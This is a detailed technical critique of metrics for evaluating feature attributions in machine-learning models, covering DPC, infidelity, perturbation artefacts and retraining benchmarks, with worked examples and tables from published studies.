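The tests of DPC used 8,290 credit records with 20 columns each and 77,227 skin-lesion images, with a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. The seven attribution methods were the gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (the variance of the gradient over noisy copies), integrated gradients, LIME and DeepLiftSHAP. The references were random numbers and, for images, an edge detector.

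The "4 744 distinct explanations" in the abstract are combinations of a method, its settings and a model, each scored over many inputs. About 95% of them are versions of LIME, so the paper analyses LIME separately. Low infidelity and high DPC both indicate a good explanation, so perfect agreement between the two metrics would give a rank correlation of −1.

| Model | Correlation without LIME | Correlation for LIME | LIME settings that no other setting beats on both metrics |
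|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 | 9 of 729 |
| Credit records, network | −0.42 | +0.70 | 21 of 729 |
| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 | 11 of 1,536 |
| Skin images, network | −0.42 | −0.64 | 13 of 1,536 |

The correlations support the claim that DPC and local infidelity are related in most of these cases, but not Iselborn and colleagues' stronger conclusion that they measure the same property. For LIME on the credit-record network, settings that did better on one metric tended to do worse on the other.

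The small numbers in the last column, which they also cite as strong agreement, are no evidence of it. All of them are higher than the count expected from two unrelated metrics. If n settings have independent random scores, that expected count is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 7 for 729 settings and 8 for 1,536.

The paper attributes the positive correlation partly to LIME settings that gave nearly every feature a value of zero. These settings ranked worst on infidelity but scored near zero on DPC, where some other settings ranked below them. The paper prefers DPC's treatment because users can easily recognise a blank explanation but may trust a wrong one. That preference is reasonable, but it is a reason to measure something other than infidelity.

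On the skin-image network, the blank settings scored within about 0.25% of nearly all the others. An attribution of zero predicts no change, so the similar scores support the explanation that LIME's predictions mostly cancel out under independent pixel noise.

The definitions of DPC and local infidelity also differ too much for the two to be closely equivalent. DPC, like ranked deletion, uses only the order of the attributions, and it replaces features entirely, whereas local infidelity adds noise. Consider f = min(x1, 1) + 0.1·x2 at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero. The gradient, (0, 0.1), predicts the effect of small noise perfectly, while the average slopes, (0.5, 0.1), do not. After one step, the gap between the two DPC curves is 0.2 for the gradient and 0.8 for the average slopes, so the average slopes score better on DPC despite their higher local infidelity.

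DPC's speed advantage over infidelity is larger when there are few explanations to compare. On the skin-image network, infidelity with 640 draws took 4,925 seconds on average, while DPC took 594 seconds with 40 model runs per image. But DPC needs new runs for every explanation, whereas infidelity can reuse its 640 draws, so infidelity needs fewer runs in total once there are more than 16 explanations per image. For the roughly 1,600 set-ups the paper tested on each image model, DPC needs about 64,000 runs per image and infidelity with shared draws needs 641.

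DPC is deterministic, and the paper calls it trustworthy for that reason. Fixing the random seed also makes an infidelity score repeatable, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. DPC has no sampling error, but its result depends on one baseline and one path through the features.

### Errors of unit and sign

A more basic mistake is to pair an attribution with the wrong description of the perturbation. For f = 3x at x = 2, the gradient is 3 and the baseline-oriented attribution is 6. Removing the feature, by setting x to 0, lowers the model's output by 6.

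| Attribution | Multiplied by | Predicted drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 3 | The change in x, 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Baseline-oriented, 6 | The removal indicator, 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Baseline-oriented, 6 | The change in x, 2 | 12 | 36 |
| Gradient, 3 | The removal indicator, 1 | 3 | 9 |

The third row multiplies by the input twice, and the fourth doesn't multiply by it at all. Neither error shows up when every feature equals 1 and the baseline is 0, as in the small model. A better check is a linear model with varied input values, where the correct attribution must have an infidelity of exactly zero.

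*FRInGe* appears to make the first of these errors. Its attributions are gradients multiplied by steps along a path, so they are already in units of output, but its infidelity formula multiplies them by input noise of width 0.02. The predicted changes are then probably close to zero for most methods, which would make the score close to the mean squared change in the logit, regardless of the map. This would explain why four versions of the method on ResNet-18 all had a reported infidelity of 0.058, even though their insertion scores ranged from 0.347 to 0.492.

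Another possible explanation is that no attribution could have an infidelity much below 0.058. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients and so should be in the right units, scored 0.057. Scoring an attribution of all zeros alongside the plain gradient would settle the question. One outlier, a variant of integrated gradients called GeoIG, had an infidelity of 3,810. That score implies an attribution vector with a length of about 3,100 but gives little information about whether its proportions are right.

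The formula in Satkiewicz and colleagues also multiplies each attribution by the change in the input. Their comparison includes integrated gradients, GradientShap and DeepLift, which in their usual forms already multiply by the difference between the input and a baseline. Unless the experiment left out that multiplication, these methods were at a disadvantage on infidelity. The experiment applied optimal scaling, but this can't correct the problem because it multiplies every pixel's attribution by the same constant.

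Sign errors are also easy to make. Infidelity defines the perturbed input as x − I. If the code adds the noise instead but doesn't flip the sign of the output change predicted from the attribution, a perfect attribution of a linear model gets four times the infidelity of an all-zero attribution. Optimal scaling hides this bug because a scaling constant of −1 corrects the sign.

### Explaining logits and scoring probabilities

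Iselborn and colleagues computed attributions for logits but evaluated them on probabilities, which they describe as common practice. For a prediction test, this is another mismatch of units. Suppose a perturbation lowers a two-class model's logit from 4 to 2, which lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.881. An attribution that correctly predicts the logit's drop of 2 has a squared error of 3.6 against the probability's drop of 0.10, while an attribution of zero has a squared error of 0.01.

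Because of this mismatch, even the gradient of their linear models, which describes the logit exactly, has an infidelity above zero. For small noise and two classes, multiplying the attribution by p(1 − p), where p is the probability, largely corrects the mismatch. With more classes, the probability also depends on the other logits, so no single constant is enough. The simplest remedy is to compute the attribution and the score from the same output, as *FRInGe* does for infidelity by using the logit.

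### Absolute values and library settings

Taking the absolute values of an attribution discards the signs needed to predict how the output changes. For f = 2·x1 − x2 at (1, 1), the correct attribution (2, −1) exactly predicts the effect of removing x1, x2 or both. Its absolute version, (2, 1), predicts drops of 2, 1 and 3, but the true drops are 2, −1 and 1. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.65 and the infidelity rises from 0 to 2.67.

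A single library option can cause this. Quantus has an "abs" setting, which Satkiewicz and colleagues turned on for faithfulness correlation to rank features by magnitude. But that metric uses signed changes in the output, so the attributions need to keep their signs too. The setting would be reasonable for a metric that compares the size of attributions with the size of the output's response, as Quantus's monotonicity correlation does.

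They changed several other Quantus settings that affect what the scores mean:

- By default, Quantus reduces an image attribution's colour channels before scoring. They turned this off, so that each channel's attribution met that channel's own change.
- Faithfulness correlation normally perturbs random individual pixels. They replaced square patches instead, with grey as the baseline.
- For infidelity, they replaced square patches with uniform random values between −1 and 1 and turned on optimal scaling.

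Captum, which Iselborn and colleagues used for infidelity, offers optimal scaling as an option, so naming the library is not enough to make a score reproducible. A paper also has to report the perturbation function, the number of draws, the model output scored, and any scaling, absolute values or channel reduction applied.

### Averaging over inputs

Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output, so inputs with large output changes can dominate an average. Suppose the mean squared change is 100 for one image and 1 for another. Method A has infidelities of 10 and 1 on the two images, and method B has 15 and 0. Method A has the better average, 5.5 against 7.5, even though on the second image it does no better than an attribution of all zeros and method B is perfect.

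Probabilities create such differences even when the logits change identically. For a two-class model, the same small change in the logit moves a probability of 0.5 about 14 times as far as a probability of 0.982, so the squared change is about 200 times as large. An average of infidelities computed on probabilities therefore mostly reflects the inputs on which the model was uncertain.

Infidelity scores can vary widely between images. Satkiewicz and colleagues report a mean infidelity of 5.6 for PullbackAscent on the VGG network, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Since infidelity can't be negative, a small number of images must have scores far above the mean.

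Dividing each input's infidelity by its own mean squared change before averaging gives every input equal weight. In the example, method A then averages 0.55 and method B 0.075. The division becomes unstable when the perturbations barely change the model's output, so it is safer to also report the median, or to leave out inputs whose mean squared change is below a threshold set before the comparison.

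## Do random perturbations avoid the off-distribution objection?

A score with no sampling error can still mislead if the perturbed inputs are unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to ranked deletion in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If the model's accuracy falls when we set features to a fixed value, we can't tell from the fall alone whether the features held information the model needed or the altered input is so strange that the model's response to it means little.

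To measure the problem, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant colour. This cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images had survived, but the original network could not use it.

This experiment chose its pixels at random, so random choice does not by itself avoid the off-distribution objection. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises the objection against sensitivity-n by name.

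Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject part of this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity" about the cause of a drop, because only the input changed. How the model would have responded if it had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

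Training data determine how a model responds to similar inputs, but its response to other inputs depends more on its architecture, random starting weights and settings such as regularisation. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues also object to explanations shaped by these other factors, which they call "socially misaligned". Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If the test replaces each word with a mask token, the resulting input is always the same and never occurred in that training. The drop for each word is then its own score minus the model's score for the mask token, which is more or less arbitrary.

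### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose that x2 and x3 are equal in every natural input, and that both are either 0 or 1. Then x2·x3 = x2, so the models 2·x1 + x2·x3 and 2·x1 + x2 agree on all natural inputs, and therefore on any test set from the same source. But at (1, 1, 1), removing feature 3 alone lowers the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second model's score unchanged.

Of the seven possible removals, only {1}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} keep x2 and x3 equal. The other four produce inputs that never occur.

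| Attribution | Infidelity for 2·x1 + x2·x3 | Infidelity for 2·x1 + x2 | Infidelity on the three natural removals, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 2/7 | 4/7 | 2/3 |

The first two attributions swap ranks between the two models. The data don't determine which model training will produce, so they don't determine which attribution ranks higher.

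Restricting the test to natural removals gives both models the same scores, but it also weakens the test. The attributions (2, 1, 0), (2, 0.5, 0.5) and even (2, 100, −99) all get a perfect score, because removing features 2 and 3 together tests only the sum of their attributions. From natural inputs we can tell that (2, 1, 1) counts the pair twice, but not how to divide a total between two redundant features.

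### How far do perturbed inputs lie from the data?

Setting random pixels to a fixed value produces inputs that are easy to recognise as artificial. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, trained a network with only three convolutional layers to detect which pixels of a CIFAR-10 image had been replaced, and its error rate was almost zero. A much deeper classifier probably responds to such pixels too.

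Removing a block also leaves an unnatural outline, but it destroys more information than removing the same area as scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared the two on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, retraining the classifier each time. With 90% of the area removed, accuracy was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for a single random rectangle. With 10% removed, it was 76% and 66%. If a model's score collapses after losing scattered pixels, the likelier cause is the image's unnatural appearance, because most of the information is still there, whereas missing information alone could explain a collapse after losing a large block. This is another reason to remove squares instead of scattered pixels.

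The choice of replacement also matters for text. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from the inputs of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. With BERT on film-review sentences, setting the removed tokens' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the same tokens with the mask token. This is probably because BERT's original training uses the mask token. The 2017 sensitivity-n experiments on text used zero vectors.

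Noise is harder to judge because a noisy image can be close to the original without resembling the data. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each of which can be scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Change to the image | Typical distance moved |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of width 0.02 | 8 |
| Gaussian noise of width 0.2 | 78 |
| A random 90% of pixels go to the mean | 368 |
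| Replacement by an unrelated photograph | 549 |

The unrelated photograph is the furthest away, and it is the only natural input of the four.

A better check is whether the perturbation breaks regularities in the data. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent CIFAR-10 pixels. If each pixel has a variance of 1, the difference between two neighbours has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.89) = 0.22. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds 2σ² to this. At σ = 0.02, the increase is negligible. At σ = 0.2, the noise raises the variance of the difference by 36%, but the variance of each pixel by only 4%. At σ = 1, the variance of the difference is about ten times its original value.

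Faint noise, such as the width of 0.02 in *FRInGe*, therefore barely disturbs this regularity, but it also tests little beyond the gradient. Testing what happens when features lose their information requires wide noise, to which the off-distribution objection still applies.

Even faint noise can produce inputs that never occur in the data. In the two-model example, x3 is always 0 or 1, so a value of 0.98 never occurs. The models' gradients at (1, 1, 1) are (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), so their outputs respond differently to even the smallest change in x3. The same can happen with photographs, because the data don't constrain a model's slope in directions in which natural images never vary.

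*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) introduces DECAF, which separates a model's response to perturbation into the three parts named in the title. On ImageNet-9 photographs, changing the procedure for revealing patches raised the total response by roughly 80%, and most of the increase was contradiction and fragility rather than evidence. This result is a good reason not to treat a larger response as stronger evidence that a feature matters, although it doesn't measure how far the perturbed images are from the data.

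As *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) points out, perturbation metrics generally don't check whether their inputs are off-distribution. Before trusting a score, an evaluator could check this with little effort by training a small detector like the one on CIFAR-10, or by measuring the model's accuracy at several masking rates.

### What independent draws fix

Random perturbations solve one problem with ranked deletion, which Rong and colleagues call class information leakage. Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a good explanation highlights the object. Deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A network retrained on these images can infer the side from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

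To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values. It classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy using masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% using the full images.

A mask drawn independently of the image and the explanation can't carry this information. The test also uses the same perturbed inputs for every attribution, so no method can score well by selecting inputs on which the model happens to perform badly.

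### Can a shared artefact still favour one attribution?

Giving every attribution the same strange inputs would make the comparison fair if the strangeness affected all scores equally. Generally it doesn't. Write the observed change as D + A, where D is the effect of the missing information and A is the extra effect of the strange input. If two attributions predict changes of p and q, the difference between their infidelities is

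E[(p − D)²] − E[(q − D)²] − 2E[A(p − q)].

The A² terms cancel, but the last term remains. The artefact favours whichever attribution has predictions that happen to move with it.

For example, suppose the small model's score falls by an extra 0.5 for every removed feature, just because the input looks odd. Over the seven removals, the fixed attributions (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5) have infidelities of 2/7 and 1/7 without this artefact, and 3/7 and 10/7 with it. The order reverses because the larger attributions predict larger drops, which are closer to the inflated ones.

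This artefact would not affect sensitivity-n, because the extra drop is the same for every set of n features. But an artefact can also depend on location. A black square creates sharp edges on a bright object and none on a black background. Attributions that multiply by the distance from a black baseline are also zero on that background, so they could score higher on a test with black squares because they match where the edges appear.

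The clearest experimental evidence of a shared bias comes from retraining benchmarks. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. It still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' retraining benchmark, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, Rong and colleagues' alternative. Taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods gave similar results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* also found that, once smoothed, its own maps performed as well on ROAR as those from smoother methods.

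Blur helps there because it makes the masks more compact, and compact masks destroy more information. Infidelity doesn't reward compactness in this way, although the evaluator's choice of blocks or scattered pixels can still favour coarse or fine maps. Satkiewicz and colleagues accept that any perturbation distribution has its own bias and limit their claims to the image-specific protocol they used.

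### Realistic replacement values

The most direct remedy is to replace missing pixels with plausible values. Rong and colleagues estimate each one as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, then add a little noise. This makes the replacements much harder to detect.

They ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining the classifier. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings correlated at only 0.14 with the most important pixels removed first and 0.05 with the least important removed first. With the neighbour-based values, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.95. The better replacements made retraining almost unnecessary, and skipping it cut the time for an evaluation from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds. The method may work less well for large regions of large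 photographs, where a smooth fill would itself look odd.

A more ambitious approach is to generate the replacement pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses inpainting to replace the original pixels with a valid alternative. In a user study, its metric ranked attribution methods in an order much closer to people's preferences than other metrics did. This is weak evidence that the metric measures faithfulness, because people judge faithfulness poorly.

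For text, Hase and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over plausible substitutes from a language model. This regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below the best replacement. They treat low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are off-distribution, but here the substitutes may have lowered it by adding evidence for the opposite answer. For example, replacing "great" with "dull" does this while leaving the review natural.

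Using realistic values also changes what removal means when features are redundant. In the two-model example, x2 = 1 implies x3 = 1, so the only realistic replacement for feature 3 is its original value, and removing it causes no drop in either model. The same is true of feature 2. Removing both features causes an average drop of 0.5 if their natural values are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The effect of removing both therefore differs from the sum of the separate effects, even for the additive model 2·x1 + x2.

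The correlation in the data now appears as an interaction in the test, so a baseline-oriented attribution can no longer reach zero infidelity on this linear model. A test that uses each feature's actual movement avoids this problem, but it never moves features 2 and 3 separately.

### Training on masked inputs

Another option is to keep the perturbations unchanged and train the model on perturbed inputs, as *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) does for a form of ranked deletion.

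1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random features missing, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. Select the features that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Remove a random portion of them, never exceeding the share used in fine-tuning.
4. Record how much the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over many draws.

To test the metric, they replaced increasing proportions of explanation maps with noise, from none to all. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the correct order is known. The table gives the rank correlation between that order and each metric's ranking for a ResNet classifier. A value of −1 is perfect, and a positive value means the metric tended to rate the noisier maps as better. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that removes a random portion of the selected features without fine-tuning.

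| Images and explanation | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

R-Fidelity does as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so much of the improvement comes from removing fewer features and choosing them at random. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. On two text datasets with a recurrent network, plain deletion already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler metric when a model keeps its accuracy under masking, as many language classifiers do.

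The same fine-tuning would suit infidelity well because its perturbation distribution is fixed in advance, so one fine-tuned model could be used to test every attribution. The ViT Shapley paper took this approach when it ran sensitivity-n on image transformers.

However, the score then describes the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. Suppose we fine-tune copies of both models from the earlier example on randomly masked inputs, with the original scores as targets. Given x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, each copy would learn to treat x3 as missing and return the score for x3 = 1. Removing either feature alone would then leave the copy's score unchanged. But removing feature 2 lowers the score by 1 in both original models, so an attribution that correctly reports this drop would look wrong when tested on the copies.

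Fine-tuning the model before deployment is safer, because the explanation and the test then concern the model in use. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every input to each training batch, with 50% to 95% of the tokens hidden. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and recovered up to 22.9 points on masked inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar method to RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. It also uses an out-of-distribution test to confirm that masked inputs were in-distribution for the model after fine-tuning.

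This training can change which explanation method looks best. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues kept only the words that a method selected and measured how far the model's confidence fell, with a smaller fall being better. For an ordinary model, the fall was 11.9 points with Anchors, which searches for words that secure the prediction, and 20.0 with LIME. For a model trained on masked inputs, the ranking reversed, with a fall of 31.0 for Anchors and 27.1 for LIME. Both methods produced new explanations for the second model, so the reversal could reflect a change in the explanations as well as in the test.

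### Retraining for each explanation

In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", Hooker and colleagues delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch, and measure their accuracy. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods at five levels of deletion and trained five networks for each combination, or 450 networks per dataset.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Only squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, two ways of combining noisy gradients, clearly beat it. If these results are right, many popular attributions are close to useless for finding informative pixels.

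Cai, Ardoin and colleagues dispute this reading in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). ROAR removes features from the highest signed attribution downwards, so features with strongly negative attributions stay in the image. A feature can count against one class because it is good evidence for another, and a retrained network can learn to use it. An explanation that correctly gives such features negative attributions therefore gets a poor score, because useful information stays in the image.

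The original experiments support them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the simple attributions, which removes the signs, those methods slightly beat the random ranking. Squared SmoothGrad improved much more, so signs can't be the whole explanation.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them. They fine-tune only the network's final layer, with 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run a second test that removes features in order of absolute attribution, and report the area between the two accuracy curves, where larger is better.

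| Attribution | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Their argument for the new tests is partly circular. They expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad on theoretical grounds, and count it in favour of their tests that it does so on three small datasets. When integrated gradients does very badly on the Swin transformer, they blame the attribution method rather than the tests, suggesting that its straight path crosses a long flat region or that interacting features cancel out. That may be correct, but they can't use the expectation to validate the tests and then drop it when the tests contradict it.

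Retraining also measures something different from infidelity, namely how much class information remains in a dataset after removal. Infidelity tests attributions against one model's response to particular changes. Retraining may be more useful to a scientist who wants to know which parts of a scan can predict a disease, but it shows little about whether an attribution of 0.3 correctly predicts a change in an existing model's output.

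### Should an explanation cover unnatural inputs?

One reply to the whole objection is that a model is a function, and an explanation of it should cover all its inputs. The models 2·x1 + x2·x3 and 2·x1 + x2 are different functions. If an attribution suits one better than the other, a test that detects this is working as intended.

A toy experiment from Hooker and colleagues supports this reply better than it supports their own conclusion. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative features first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that testing without retraining had made a terrible ranking look good.

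But one source of noise affects all 16 features, so the model can use the uninformative ones to cancel it. In a simpler version, x1 is the signal plus noise, x2 is the noise alone, and the model computes x1 − x2. Although x2 alone is uninformative about the label, removing it makes the prediction much worse. An attribution of zero would reflect that x2 is uninformative alone, but it would miss the model's reliance on x2. The test without retraining therefore correctly measured a large effect.

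The reply fits uses in which unnatural inputs can arise. If a sensor fails and x3 drops to zero, the first model's score changes and the second's does not, and an engineer needs to know that. The reply also fits security testing, where an attacker can choose inputs that no dataset contains. Even then, the perturbations have to resemble the expected failures or attacks. Random black squares are a tiny fraction of unnatural images, and accurate predictions for them don't guarantee accuracy for others.

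It fits much less well when the explanation has to justify a decision about a person. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. If a test sets the monthly salary in the loan application to zero but leaves the annual income at 60,000 dollars, the resulting record describes an applicant who can't exist. The model's response to that record shows how the model behaves, but it is a poor basis for telling a real applicant why the lender refused.

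When both kinds of use matter, an evaluator can score natural and unnatural perturbations separately. For the model 2·x1 + x2·x3, the attribution (2, 1, 0) has an infidelity of zero on the three natural removals and 0.5 on the four unnatural ones. The combined score of 2/7 does not show that all of the attribution's errors are on inputs that never occur.

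## Do the metrics agree with each other and with known answers?

If we know what a model relied on, we can check whether explanations with better scores are also better at revealing it. Yeh and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 with composite images that were half picture (a bird or a frog) and half caption. They trained one model on images in which the picture and caption always matched. For another, they swapped in a picture of the wrong class 60% of the time, so only the caption was reliable.

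They then tested each model with only the picture or only the caption. The model trained on matching pairs had an accuracy of 0.9 with the picture and 0.5 (chance) with the caption. The other model had an accuracy of 0.98 with the caption and 0.5 with the picture. So the first model used the picture and the second used the caption.

Sixteen people looked at the images, the predictions and the explanations, and guessed which half the model had used. Each person judged four explanations for each of the two models, which gives 32 answers per explanation.

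| Explanation | Infidelity | Accuracy of the guesses | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Minimiser for the two halves | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgement. The two rankings do match, but guessing would give about 16 correct answers, so the first three rows show no sign that the explanations helped. Successive scores in those rows also differ by only one answer. The evidence for the metric therefore comes from one explanation, the minimiser, which clearly did help, because guessing would produce 28 or more correct answers only about once in 100,000 tries.

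The minimiser also had a large advantage because its perturbations removed the left or right half of the image, the same halves that participants had to compare. These removals determine only the total attribution of each half, so the explanation amounted to the two numbers participants needed. The other methods produced a value for every pixel, and participants had to add them up by eye. A fairer comparison would have shown the two totals for every method.

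The known answer isn't fully independent of the metric either. When the picture and caption always matched, the training data couldn't be used to tell which half the model would use, so Yeh and colleagues tested this by withholding one half at a time. That is nearly the same measurement used to compute the infidelity minimiser. The study does show that an explanation fitted to the right question can help people answer it. Showing that infidelity identifies helpful explanations in general would require perturbations less closely matched to the question, such as perturbing small squares anywhere in the image.

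### Randomising the final layer

Another check is to replace a network's weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 that this should change the explanation, because an explanation that stays the same can't depend on those weights. Yeh and colleagues randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. A lower correlation means a larger change.

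| Attribution | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Minimiser for square removal | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When signs were kept, all five explanations changed a lot after the randomisation, and Yeh and colleagues count them all as passing. Taking absolute values raised the correlations to about 0.6 for every method except the minimiser. The earlier layers were intact, so the same edges and textures probably still produced large attributions, but with different signs. Many published heatmaps show only absolute values, so readers could have trouble telling the trained network from the randomised one.

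Yeh and colleagues take the minimiser's low correlation of 0.28 as evidence that low infidelity goes with faithfulness. This evidence is weak because infidelity uses signed attributions, and with signs included, the smoothed gradient changed more than the minimiser did. A map of random numbers, redrawn each time, would have a correlation of about zero and so score better than all of them. The check can detect an explanation that ignores the model, but it can't rank the explanations that pass.

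### Planted answers

Experimenters can also create images in which they know which parts should matter to the model. According to Gevaert and colleagues, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from one set of photographs onto scenes from another and trained models to classify either the object or the scene. An explanation of a scene classifier should then give little weight to the object. Gevaert and colleagues left this test out of their comparison because it works only with that dataset.

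They used Impact Coverage instead, which can work with any classifier of reasonably large images. The experimenter adds an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the classifier's output, and computes an attribution for the altered image. If the patch has k pixels, the test takes the k pixels with the highest attributions and divides the number that fall inside the patch by the total number of pixels in either set. A score of 1 means the highest attributions cover the patch exactly.

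Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP clearly beat the other methods on this test. Both produced coarse maps, Grad-CAM because it enlarges a small grid from a late layer and KernelSHAP because it worked on image segments. Coarse maps tend to highlight one compact region, which may partly explain their success because a patch has a similar shape.

A planted patch also shows where the evidence is, but not how much attribution each pixel should get. An attribution could put all its highest values on the patch and still poorly predict the effect of removing part of the patch. Linear models are better here because every feature's correct attribution is known. Iselborn and colleagues trained linear models in 2025 and found that ranked deletion gave the correct attributions scores barely above those of random numbers.

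Infidelity can also disagree with a known answer. Suppose we add a fourth feature that the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 ignores. The correct attribution for that feature is zero. With four features, there are fifteen ways to remove at least one, and we treat them as equally likely in the table.

| Attribution | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Occlusion (2, 1, 1, 0) | 0.267 |
| Integrated gradients (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.133 |
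| The same, with 0.1 for the unused feature | 0.112 |
| Best attribution with zero for the unused feature (2.125, 0.625, 0.625, 0) | 0.083 |
| Minimiser (2.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.080 |

Giving the unused feature 4 an attribution of 0.1 improves integrated gradients' score, and the minimiser does the same. Integrated gradients underestimates the drop in most of these removals. An attribution to feature 4 raises the predicted drop whenever that feature is removed, usually along with others, and so partly offsets the underestimate. The effect is small here and comes entirely from the interaction between features 2 and 3, since on an additive model the minimiser would give feature 4 exactly zero. Still, it means that a lower infidelity doesn't guarantee a more accurate list of the features a model uses.

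### How closely do the metrics agree?

Known answers are rare, so most researchers compare the metrics with each other. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) used reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the study found that scores depended heavily on details such as whether removed pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and that metrics supposed to measure the same property did not appear to do so.

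Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Their metrics included sensitivity-n, infidelity with square removal and with a noisy baseline, several forms of ranked deletion, and Impact Coverage. For each attribution method, they computed the rank correlation between two metrics' scores across the images, then averaged over the methods. Most pairs of metrics had relatively low correlations, and Gevaert and colleagues concluded that the metrics may measure different underlying properties.

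This conclusion may be right, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look. They measure whether two metrics agree about which images a method explains well, but most evaluators want to know which method is better. For example, the mean squared output change might be 1 for one image and 100 for another.

| Image | Method | Correlation of predicted and observed changes | Infidelity after optimal scaling |
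|---|---|---|---|
| Small output changes | A | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Small output changes | B | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Large output changes | A | 0.9 | 19 |
| Large output changes | B | 0.8 | 36 |

For simplicity, this assumes that both series have a mean of zero. Both metrics rank method A above method B on both images. But within each method, the image with the better correlation has the worse infidelity, so the metrics would disagree completely in a comparison across images. This is because infidelity, unlike sensitivity-n, depends on how much the model's output varies.

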